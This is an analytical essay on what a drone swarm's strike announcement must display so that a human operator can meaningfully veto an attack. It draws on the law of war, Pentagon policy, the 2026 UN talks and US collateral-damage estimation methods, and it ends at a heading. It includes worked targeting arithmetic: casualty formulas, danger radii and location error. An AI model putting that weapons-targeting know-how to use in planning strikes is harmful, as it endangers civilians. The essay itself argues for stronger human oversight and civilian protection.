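# What a drone swarm's engagement announcement must show for a human to be able to veto it

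## The engagement announcement and what a veto has to achieve

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate their movements and tasks among themselves, without a pilot for each one. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes a swarm from a large group of machines by the units' ability to coordinate with one another and respond to a changing environment. People still give the orders, such as to search an area or protect a boundary. Software then distributes the tasks, and the drones work out the details, for example by following a leader or by a kind of vote.

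Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call direct control of a swarm's individual units "both impossible and counterproductive", and they conclude that human involvement has to shift towards the swarm as a whole. Control at that level is poorly suited to attacks, because a strike hits a particular vehicle, building or person, however many drones helped to find it. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), suggests keeping a person involved at that point through safeguards that guarantee the operator an alert, and enough time to intervene, before the weapon attacks.

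That alert is the engagement announcement, a drone or swarm's message to its operator that it is about to attack a particular target. The veto window is the time the operator then has to stop the attack. The question is what the message must contain for the veto to be useful. Swarms were still in testing when Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote, and most of the useful evidence comes from related tasks, such as supervising a few simulated drones or working with an automated aid in a cockpit.

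### From detection to strike

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack the "kill chain" or the "detect-to-engage" sequence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the steps that weapon designers have automated (CNAS, 2021): acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting human operators to them, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to the target.

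For a drone with a camera, the sequence is roughly as follows. Software picks out an object in the video (detection) and follows it from frame to frame (tracking). Image-recognition software then labels the object, for example as a "truck" (classification). Other software checks the label and position against the mission orders. If everything matches, the drone sends its announcement, and it strikes when the veto window closes unless a human has vetoed the strike.

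By the time the announcement reaches the operator, software has already found the object, classified it and checked it against the rules, and an early mistake can pass through every later step. If the classifier labels a civilian lorry as a military truck, the rules check will treat it as a military truck and may well pass it. An operator who sees the label and the passed check may take them for two independent pieces of evidence, even though the check depends on the label.

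### Silence lets the attack proceed

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an attack and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, it attacks unless a person objects. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978, which Cummings and Mitchell reproduce in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a restricted time to veto before it acts automatically. At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

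Levels 5 and 6 could use the same screen, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. The operator may be looking at another drone, be unable to decide, or lose the radio link. Under consent, no attack happens in any of these cases, whereas under exception the attack goes ahead in all of them, unless the designers have added a rule for lost links. If the veto window is too short for anyone to use, a level 6 system is in practice a level 7 system.

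Writers on law and policy usually speak of "loops" instead of levels. A human in the loop must authorise each attack. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of human-on-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Weapons that fire without individual approval already exist. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which its makers designed to destroy incoming Russian drones in this way. Its targets are drones, though, and mistakenly intercepting one is different from mistakenly attacking a truck that may have people in it.

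According to the ICRC, an operator on the loop needs three things: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a permanent communication link. A veto button provides the mechanism, and a veto window provides some time. Awareness is harder to provide, because an operator watching many drones may know almost nothing about a given target until the announcement arrives, and the announcement then has to supply most of what they learn about it.

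### An invented example

An announcement could take many forms. In this invented example, one drone in a swarm of twenty announces that it will attack in 12 seconds. The operator's display shows a picture and four short lines of text.

| Field on the display | What it claims | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A cropped image | This is the object the drone will attack | The drone's camera; software trims the frame around the object |
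| "Military truck 95%" | The object is a military truck, and the classifier's confidence in that label is 95% | Image-recognition software on the drone |
| "Inside permitted area" | The object stands where the mission's orders allow attacks | The drone's estimate of the object's position, which software compares with a boundary that staff drew beforehand |
| "Rules check passed" | The attack meets the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when, where and against whom it may use force | Software that tests the label, place and time against conditions that staff entered before the mission |
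| "Civilian harm: low" | The attack would probably do little harm to civilians and civilian objects | A collateral damage estimate, which is a calculation of that harm before the attack |

A building stands 40 metres from the truck. None of the four lines mentions it, and whether it appears in the picture depends on how tightly the software cropped the frame.

These fields are realistic. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes an exchange in which an operator enters a target's coordinates and the system returns its own coordinates and assessments, including one of collateral damage. The paper also reports a dispute relevant to a display this short. Some engineers hold that good interface design can make technical and tactical complexity manageable. Many experts in cognitive systems engineering, the study of how people and complex machines work together,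 reply that such a design only hides the complexity from the user. "Civilian harm: low", for example, hides from the operator the assumptions made about the weapon, the building and who is inside it.

The attack could be a wrong engagement, meaning one that a fully informed operator would have stopped. The truck might belong to a farmer, or it might be military but parked outside a building full of families. Labels that the classifier scores at 95% might not be right 95 times in 100. The law of war includes a duty to cancel certain attacks. The operator is far from fully informed, because four of the five fields give only conclusions, and only the picture lets the operator check any of them.

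### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Psychologists call the first an error of commission, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer recommended it. The second is an error of omission, such as when a pilot misses a failing engine because no alarm sounded.

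Under management by exception, an operator who believes a false "military truck 95%" and an operator who never thinks about the building, because no warning about it appeared, both do nothing, and both attacks proceed. Under consent, the operator would have had to press a button for the strike to happen, and might have looked again first. Errors of omission matter so much here because the strike goes ahead when the operator fails to notice a problem.

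Omission errors also seem harder to train away than commission errors. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid, and found that omission errors came from having the aid and not from general complacency. People with the aid did modestly better on the events where it did not err, so removing it would lose that benefit. In an aviation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained people about automation bias and the errors it produces. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and two-person crews missed unannounced problems as often as people working alone. Neither study involved weapons or a 12-second limit. I still expect the pattern to carry over, because the absence of a warning caused the omission errors in both studies, and a short announcement leaves out a great deal.

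The closest experiment to a drone veto dates from 2005. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes it in full, and Cummings and Mitchell describe it more briefly. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired by itself once preset rules of engagement were met, which required the drone to be at its assigned target, armed, and within the scheduled time. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a box appeared, yellow for arming and red for firing, that let the operator veto it. Sometimes a message in a separate chat window removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed the message could let a drone destroy that target anyway.

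People with the veto box scored highest on questions about the current situation, but they destroyed more wrong targets than people at the two middle levels. Cummings and Mitchell read this as evidence of automation bias, but the evidence is weak. There were only eight wrong strikes in the experiment, the difference between levels was not statistically significant, and the people who fired everything by hand also did worse than the middle groups, which automation bias cannot explain. Workload had a clearer effect, with seven of the eight wrong strikes in the busier of the two sessions. The design of the box may be the more useful lesson, because its colour showed that a drone was about to fire, but the information that made the strike wrong was in another window.

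Mitchell and colleagues counted all these strikes as errors of commission, because a wrong action took place. That label is misleading for the operators with the veto box, since the software fired and they failed to stop it. Anyone comparing studies of automation bias has to check which convention the researchers used.

People can also trust a machine too little and reject its advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who have watched an algorithm make forecasts often choose a human forecaster over it, even after seeing the algorithm do better, because they lose confidence in it faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The participants chose a forecaster at leisure, so the finding is weak evidence of how often a hurried operator would veto. But it suggests that after one notorious bad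 strike, operators might veto sound attacks along with bad ones, so an increase in vetoes would not prove that their judgment had improved.

### Telling support from reassurance

An operator's vetoes are useful to the extent that they stop the wrong engagements and let the right ones proceed. The ability to tell the two apart is called discrimination. A display supports judgment if operators discriminate better with it than without it. A display that makes them accept more attacks or feel surer of their decisions, but leaves their discrimination unchanged, only reassures them.

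The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how well people tell a signal from noise:

d′ = z(share of wrong engagements vetoed) − z(share of right engagements vetoed)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares give negative ones. An operator who vetoes the same share of right and wrong engagements has a d′ of 0, whether they veto nearly everything or hardly anything.

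An operator who vetoes 80% of wrong engagements and 10% of right ones has d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.12. A second operator, who vetoes 50% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones, has d′ = 0 − (−2.05), or about 2.05. The two operators tell wrong engagements from right ones almost equally well, but the second lets through half of the wrong ones and the first only a fifth, because the second needs stronger evidence before vetoing.

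Suppose these are the same operator before and after someone adds "rules check passed" to the display. Needless vetoes have fallen from 10% to 2%, and the operator may well feel more confident. By the test, the new line has only reassured them. If needless vetoes had fallen to 2% while the operator still caught 80% of the wrong engagements, d′ would have risen to about 2.90, and the line would have helped the operator tell wrong engagements from right ones.

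Accuracy alone would not reveal this. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 announcements, 50 are wrong. With the old display, the operator stops 40 of the wrong attacks and needlessly vetoes 95 right ones, so 89.5% of decisions are correct. With the new display, the operator stops 25 and needlessly vetoes 19, so 95.6% are correct, but 25 wrong attacks go ahead instead of 10. An operator who never vetoed anything would be correct 95% of the time.

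The same figures show why d′ should not be used alone. The two displays have nearly equal d′, but one lets 15 more wrong attacks go ahead, which matters to the people near them. A comparison of displays needs both veto rates as well as d′, plus a judgment about how many needless vetoes a force should tolerate to prevent one wrong strike. It also requires knowing which engagements were wrong, which an experimenter can arrange in advance but an army often cannot establish even afterwards. Time-outs have to count as acceptances, because the attack goes ahead if the operator is still reading when the 12 seconds run out.

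## What law and policy require the operator to be able to judge

Most of the reasons an operator could have for a veto come from the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precautions in attack are the practical steps attackers take to respect both principles, such as verifying what the target is or choosing a weapon that will do less damage around it. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but governments disagree on whether such weapons also need their own binding rules.

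### The three grounds for stopping an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the rules on precautions in attack. Paragraph 2(a) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Under paragraph 2(b), attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it later becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty does not limit this second duty to planners, and lawyers generally read it as covering anyone who carries out the attack and can still stop it, which includes an operator with a veto.

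Each ground puts a different question to the operator.

| Ground in Article 57(2)(b) | Question for the operator | Facts that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is not military | Does this object contribute to the enemy's military action now, and would destroying it bring a definite advantage? | What the object is, what people are using it for, and how recent that information is |
| The target has special protection | Does the law shield this target for a separate reason, such as medical use? | A red cross or red crescent, or an entry on a list of protected sites |
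| Civilian harm would be excessive | Would the strike do too much harm to civilians for what it would achieve? | Who and what is within reach of the weapon, and what the strike is for |

A classifier's label answers only part of the first question. Under the Protocol, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, so an operator who knows that the object is a tank has most of what they need to judge it. Recognition helps much less when an object is military only because of its use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service before the strike. The label "bus" would be correct throughout, but the operator would need to know who is on board, or at least when somebody last saw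 soldiers getting on. For this reason, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

Special protection can make a correct label misleading. An army ambulance is a military truck, so the label "military truck 95%" could be accurate even though the attack would be unlawful. The operator may not see the emblem if it is on the side of the vehicle and the drone is viewing it from above. The law also protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, but a still picture would not show a soldier raising his hands after the drone sent its announcement. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations like these.

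The third question requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, but the invented display in the previous section gives only a collateral damage estimate, "Civilian harm: low". Low harm might be acceptable if the truck is about to launch a missile, but excessive if the truck is empty and broken down. In a swarm, the advantage can also disappear between the mission order and the announcement. If another drone has already wrecked the truck, a second strike achieves almost nothing and endangers the same building again.

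The duty to stop depends on what becomes apparent, so what the display shows matters legally. An operator whose screen never showed the building has arguably not broken paragraph 2(b) by staying silent, because nothing about the building became apparent to them. But a force would not escape responsibility by showing operators less. Its planners must still do everything feasible to verify targets, and Article 57 opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The failure would lie with the people who designed the display and planned the mission.

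When there is doubt, the Protocol treats a person as a civilian and presumes that a house or school is not in military use. Management by exception instead resolves doubt in favour of the attack. The Protocol's word "suspend" suggests a partial remedy, a "hold" button next to the veto. Pressing it would stop the clock and make the drone wait for approval, moving that one engagement to management by consent. Without such a button, an operator who is unsure has to either veto the attack or let it proceed.

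The United States and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as customary law, which would bind them.

### What the Pentagon asks of an interface

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive does not oblige a person to approve each strike. It has three requirements for the interface between people and machine:

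- trained operators can readily understand it;
- it gives them feedback on the system's status;
- it provides clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

All three concern the machine. Feedback on status would naturally include which drone is attacking, whether its radio link works and what mode it is in, and could perhaps include the classifier's confidence. It would not obviously include the presence of a building 40 metres from the target, so the invented display might well comply with the directive as it stands.

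Another clause, more useful to a person with a veto, requires the weapon to complete an engagement within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone that found its truck just outside the permitted area would have to do one or the other. This protection depends on which limits were set. If nobody specified a minimum distance from occupied buildings, the truck's closeness to one would not trigger the requirement.

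It is not entirely clear whether this version is still in force. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, July 2026) still called for an update to the definitions, which suggests that the Pentagon had not replaced them by then.

The Pentagon has changed its doctrine on targeting, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. Officials approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is management by exception if the person monitoring can stop the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions,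 but that describes current practice and is consistent with a plan to change it later. The chapter calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions that people make with AI, but does not provide them. The Pentagon has not published the document, so outsiders cannot check whether it covers what the person monitoring should see.

### The United Nations text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts drafted "elements" of a possible agreement, and on 4 September 2026 it adopted a non-binding final report by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to governments a week later. In the United Nations' automatic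 transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists a requirement for control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, a specification of how people exercise them, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

Earlier drafts required more. The ICRC's working paper describes the July draft as requiring autonomous weapons to operate in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way, and urges governments to keep that language. The chair began to loosen the text on 3 September. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, he tells delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the new wording requires only that "it can be understood". According to his later summary, "it" means the use and anticipated effects of the weapon. The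 change could matter for a veto because an announcement that an operator could understand after a minute's study might satisfy the looser wording, even if no one could take it in within 12 seconds.

The next day's changes went further. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Negotiators also cut references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker text. The loss of explainability and traceability matters most for an announcement. A rule on explainability could have supported a demand for the reasons behind "military truck 95%", and a rule on traceability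 a demand to know where "rules check passed" came from.

The last session also changed the earlier drafts' "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" now modifies only "judgment". On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked negotiators to apply the word to both. Greece also preferred the older order, but according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If the text does make that clear, the change makes little practical difference.

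It is harder to establish whether the adopted text addresses automation bias. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), asked for measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A later draft still had a provision on it, which one delegation praises in a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch does not list the provision among the late deletions, so it may have survived. The chair's summary does not mention it, and governments had not published the text when The Express Tribune carried a news agency's report, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), two days after the adoption. Even if the provision survived, a force could easily claim to comply by pointing to a training course, although training did not reduce errors of omission in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

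The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse their elements in November 2026 and decide how work should continue. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to open negotiations on a rulebook. The CCW decides by consensus, so any country can block a proposal, and this one failed. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A binding CCW rule on what an operator must see is therefore unlikely before 2028 and may never come.

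### What the research institutes recommend

The most detailed public guidance comes from a research report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), published jointly by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It combines three kinds of control. Commanders can limit the weapon itself, for example by restricting its target types, area and duration of use, and by including a means of switching it off. They can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also have a person supervise the weapon and intervene. Together these measures should give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and the ability to limit those effects as the law requires.

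The three kinds of control can partly substitute for each other, which affects how much an announcement has to convey. If a swarm operates for half an hour over open sea with no civilian ships nearby, the operator needs almost no information from the announcement to judge the risk to civilians. The operator needs much more from it when the swarm is over a town.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend that states work out how such measures apply in practice, and that forces consider human control when they research, develop and buy weapons. They also want any new rules to focus on human obligations rather than technological fixes, so that the rules do not go out of date. That is a good reason for a treaty not to specify which fields the operator's screen must show, but it leaves that choice to whoever builds the screen.

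Puscas, writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds that an interface gives operators effective control only if it lets them achieve their goals and they have adequate training. Training has to give them an accurate idea of how the system behaves and how far to trust it, which is harder if the system keeps learning after the training ends. She also suggests building explanations into the interface, such as a dashboard that shows part of the software's process, but warns that these additions make the operator's task more complex and can compromise human control. That risk may matter more than the benefit of an explanation when the operator has 12 seconds.

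The directive's interface clauses, the recommendations of Boulanin and colleagues, and Puscas's key findings call for general qualities such as clarity, feedback and the ability to intervene, but none of them prescribes what an announcement must contain. Public accounts of the UN text do not mention a list of contents either. Designers therefore have to work out the contents from the three legal grounds, and the result depends on when they think a person has to make the judgment.

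### Whether people can judge an attack in advance

In 2025 the chair of the UN expert group put this disagreement to governments, asking whether people must always exercise judgment and control when the weapon selects and engages a target, or can sometimes do so more indirectly, before it selects one. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a Reaching Critical Will newsletter on the talks, reproduces the question.

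Several governments favour leaving room for advance judgment. In one United Nations transcript, a delegation argues that who determines the target matters more than exactly when, because planners who have determined a specific target have already made the critical judgment. Turkey went further just before the adoption. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier, and that it should not be read as requiring constant direct control. There is also a practical case for advance judgment, since planners may have hours, maps and a lawyer to consult, whereas the operator has 12 seconds. Crews who fire long-range missiles also make most of their judgments before launch.

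If planners have already made the judgment, the announcement only needs to show what has changed since. For example, if staff approved an attack on a particular truck because it was carrying ammunition and the building beside it was empty, the display could show a single line, "Change since approval: two people have entered the building", which is much quicker to read than a full account of the target.

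A blank space on such a display can mean that nothing has changed or that the drone never looked at the building again. It can also mean that staff never recorded the empty building as a condition of their approval, so the software would not report two people going inside. The operator sees the same screen in all three cases, which invites errors of omission. A safer version would take longer to read, but it would list the conditions behind the approval and when the drone last checked each one, for example "Building empty: not checked since 06:10".

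Others hold that a person must be able to judge each attack as it happens. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records a few participants in the talks calling for the text to emphasise that human judgment and control must always be retained. The legal case for this is that the Protocol ties the definition of a military objective to the circumstances at the time, and paragraph 2(b) exists because those circumstances change. Boulanin and colleagues add that an autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger it, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Without knowing which truck the weapon will hit, nobody can weigh that truck's value against the danger to a particular building.

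On this view, the operator must be able to answer all three legal questions afresh from each announcement. The announcement therefore has to include a picture wide enough to show the surroundings, the object's current use, any protective sign, the people nearby and the purpose of the strike. Supporters of advance judgment can fairly object that an operator with 12 seconds to read all this would accept most of it unchecked. But if the time is too short, the consistent response is to lengthen the veto window or make the drone wait for approval, because trimming the message would remove the facts that the judgment depends on.

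Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. If sending out the whole swarm is a single attack, a commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage once, before launch, but if each of twenty strikes is an attack, someone has to make that judgment for every strike. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not settle how to count them.

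At the final session, the chair recorded that "specific group of targets" in the UN text means targets that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of objects within which the system chooses. He was explaining which weapons the text covers, not when people must judge, but the same distinction separates cases where advance judgment is plausible from cases where it is not. Staff who order a strike on one truck have considered that truck, but if they send a swarm to attack military trucks in an area, they have considered only a category. When a drone finds a truck there, no person has yet judged it, so there is no earlier judgment against which the display could report a change. The delegation that defended advance judgment confined its argument to specific targets that people had determined, so its reasoning does not cover this case, although Turkey's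 broader reading might.

An announcement should therefore show whether staff chose the target or a drone found it. If it reads "Chosen by staff at 06:10", a short message about changes would be enough, provided it also showed what the drone had rechecked. If it reads "Found by drone 7, 40 seconds ago", the operator is the first person to consider this truck and needs the full set of facts. The invented display does not distinguish between the two cases.

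## How location, rules of engagement and civilian harm are checked before display

Three lines of the invented display, "Civilian harm: low", "Inside permitted area" and "Rules check passed", report checks completed before the operator sees anything. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives the fullest account in published doctrine of how US forces make such checks for ordinary strikes. It is the newest public edition of the instruction. The trade publication Defense Daily describes its successor as classified, so current practice may differ in detail. The Joint Chiefs wrote for trained analysts who plan aircraft and artillery strikes, not for a drone that announces its own attack, but a designer who wanted "Civilian harm: low" to have a definite meaning would probably start from their method.

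### Five levels that can all end in "low"

The method starts from five questions. Has anyone positively identified the target, meaning established with reasonable certainty that it is lawful? Are civilians or protected objects within the weapon's reach? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them? If not, how many civilian casualties should the force expect? And would the harm be excessive for the expected gain, or does a higher commander have to decide? The estimate informs the proportionality judgment in the last question but does not replace it. The French forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents the estimate as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework.

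The analyst who estimates collateral damage confirms that someone has identified the target but does not identify it independently, so the rest of the estimate takes the target's identity as given. If a targeted truck belongs to a farmer, the estimate can still be "low", because it covers harm to civilians around the target and not to the driver. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so a "low" estimate largely leaves out the most common cause of civilian harm.

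For most of the remaining work, the analyst compares the distance from the target to the nearest "collateral object", usually a civilian or protected building, with the collateral effects radius. This radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with an allowance for error. If the distance is at least as large as the radius, the estimate is low and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst goes on to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapon usually gives a smaller radius.

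| Level | What the analyst uses | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers nearly every conventional US weapon | Nearly any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius for guided munitions | Guided munitions only |
| 3 | The radius of a particular warhead, sometimes with a particular fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The distance at which the warhead's blast would damage a given type of building | That warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target |
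| 5 | An estimate of civilian casualties | The attack, if the estimate stays within a limit in the operation's orders |

Level 1 also screens for targets that serve civilians as well as the military, and for hazards such as toxic chemicals or flooding. Either can require a casualty estimate, whatever the distances are.

A "low" rating still allows some risk. For Levels 1 to 3, the Joint Chiefs set the radius at the distance where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 instead uses a 1% limit on blast damage to buildings and assumes that civilians are indoors.

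A small drone attacking a parked truck would probably have to skip Level 4, because that level relies on the ground or a substantial structure to absorb the warhead's fragments, and a truck is unlikely to do so. Some warheads with negligible fragmentation are excepted. If no exception applies, a case rated high at Level 3 goes straight to the casualty estimate.

### How "low" can include casualties

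At Level 5, the analyst multiplies three numbers for each building or open space that the weapon could affect:

expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The number of people comes from a table for the country or region. The table lists types of building, such as schools and restaurants, with separate figures for day, night and special events. For a building near a guided weapon's target, the casualty factor is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half.

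Suppose the building 40 metres from the truck is a four-storey block of flats, 100 feet by 50, and the radius is about 45 metres, which covers a quarter of the building. All the figures here are illustrative, because the real radius tables are on a classified network. The total floor area is 20,000 square feet, so 5,000 count as affected. If the table gives 2 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 6 by night, the estimate is 5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 casualties by day and 5 × 6 × 0.25 = 7.5 by night. The analyst rounds these up to 3 and 8.

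The next step is to compare the totals with the casualty cutoff value, the highest number of expected civilian casualties that an operation's rules allow without special approval. With a cutoff of 5, the result would be "low" with the restriction "Day attack only", even though three civilian casualties are expected. At Level 1, by contrast, "low" means that almost no weapon would reach a known civilian building.

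If the day, night and special-event figures all exceed the cutoff, the estimate is "high", and the attack needs approval from the defense secretary or the president unless they have delegated that authority. An attack with a low estimate can still go to a higher commander if it might, for example, release toxic chemicals or have effects across a border.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that without a numerical limit on civilian casualties, commanders don't have to discuss how many are acceptable. But the limit depends on the operation, so a number of casualties considered "low" in one campaign could be considered "high" in another.

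The formal result of a civilian harm check includes the level and the weapon class and, where they apply, the fuze, the direction of approach and the casualty figures. If a designer shortens this to "low", the operator can't see the expected number of casualties or the conditions under which the result holds.

### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not count civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. Analysts should count a crowd they can foresee, such as one at a parade, but a family that happens to walk past the truck would not change the result.

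The method also excludes secondary explosions, because analysts cannot consistently predict them. A truck full of ammunition is more worth attacking than an empty one, but the ammunition's explosion could reach well beyond the radius. The estimate assumes that the weapon works as designed, and the Joint Chiefs warn that the true radius can be significantly larger on flat, open ground.

How the method treats small drone munitions is less clear. None of its three weapon classes (guided munitions, unguided bombs and surface-to-surface ballistic munitions) is specific to them, although a drone that steers itself into a truck would fit most naturally among the guided munitions. But the Joint Chiefs do not require an estimate for aircraft-mounted direct-fire weapons of up to 105 mm, including 2.75-inch rockets, on the grounds that the danger comes from where the rounds land, not from how far each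 explosion reaches. A force that stretched this exemption to small drones would still be bound by the law of war but would not need a formal estimate, so "Civilian harm: low" on the display might reflect little more than the small size of the warhead.

An operator watching the picture could add most where the civilian harm estimate has a gap, for example by seeing a pedestrian whom the estimate does not count. But an operator who does not know that the estimate excludes pedestrians may assume that "low" already accounts for them.

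The instruction gives commanders some protection against this by requiring staff to tell them about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the measures that reduce the estimate, including the source and quality of the information. Staff must also never present a Level 5 figure as a precise casualty count. Staff owe these duties to commanders, so a designer could follow the method and still show the operator a single word.

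It is also uncertain how often a "low" estimate proves right. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that a Joint Staff study recommended validating the estimates against real-world data in 2010, and that a follow-on study recommended it again in 2018. The Pentagon considers its process rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes. These updates may well improve the estimates, but an operator cannot learn from them how far to trust a particular estimate.

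A civilian harm estimate for a target that the drone itself found would probably involve less analysis. When time is short, US forces use a "field" estimate, typically a verbal one from aircrew or a controller near the fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk, and they want a certified analyst in the approval chain. Software could do the arithmetic faster than aircrew, but nobody would have studied the target beforehand.

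### Location error and permitted areas

A drone's position for a target is always an estimate. The usual measure of its uncertainty is TLE90, where TLE stands for target location error. It is the radius of a circle that contains the target's true position 90% of the time. A similar figure, CE90, describes how close the weapon lands to its aimpoint. The two combine as:

total error = √(TLE90² + CE90²)

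Suppose the location error is 12 metres and the delivery error is 5 metres, which combine to 13 metres as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the warhead is dangerous out to 20 metres, adding the 13 metres of error gives a radius of 33 metres. The building is 40 metres away, 7 metres outside that radius.

Suppose jamming degrades the drone's navigation and doubles the location error to 24 metres. The total error rises to about 25 metres and the danger radius to about 45, as in the casualty example. The building, 40 metres away, is now inside that radius, and the estimate is three casualties by day. With a cutoff of 5 casualties, a daytime operator would see "Civilian harm: low" with or without the jamming. Before the jamming, "Building 40 m, danger radius 33 m" would at least show how narrow the margin is.

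A drone that steers by its camera could hit the right truck even with the wrong coordinates. But the error would still affect every comparison with a map, including the distance to a building whose position comes only from a database. Measuring the 40 metres in the drone's own camera image would avoid part of the problem.

These calculations also assume that the truck is parked. If it is moving, the distance at detonation is what matters, and a truck at 36 km/h covers 120 metres in 12 seconds. The Joint Chiefs allow analysts to draw the radius around buildings along the route instead, and to rate a strike inside any of those areas as "high". Software could repeat that test until impact, since a "low" rating from the start of the veto window might be wrong by the end.

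Location error affects the permitted-area check in the same way. If the truck appears to be 10 metres inside a straight boundary, the display would read "Inside permitted area" whether the location error is 12 metres or 24 metres. The chance that the truck is really outside is about 4% in the first case and about 19% in the second, assuming that errors follow the same bell curve in every direction.

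### No-strike lists and empty searches

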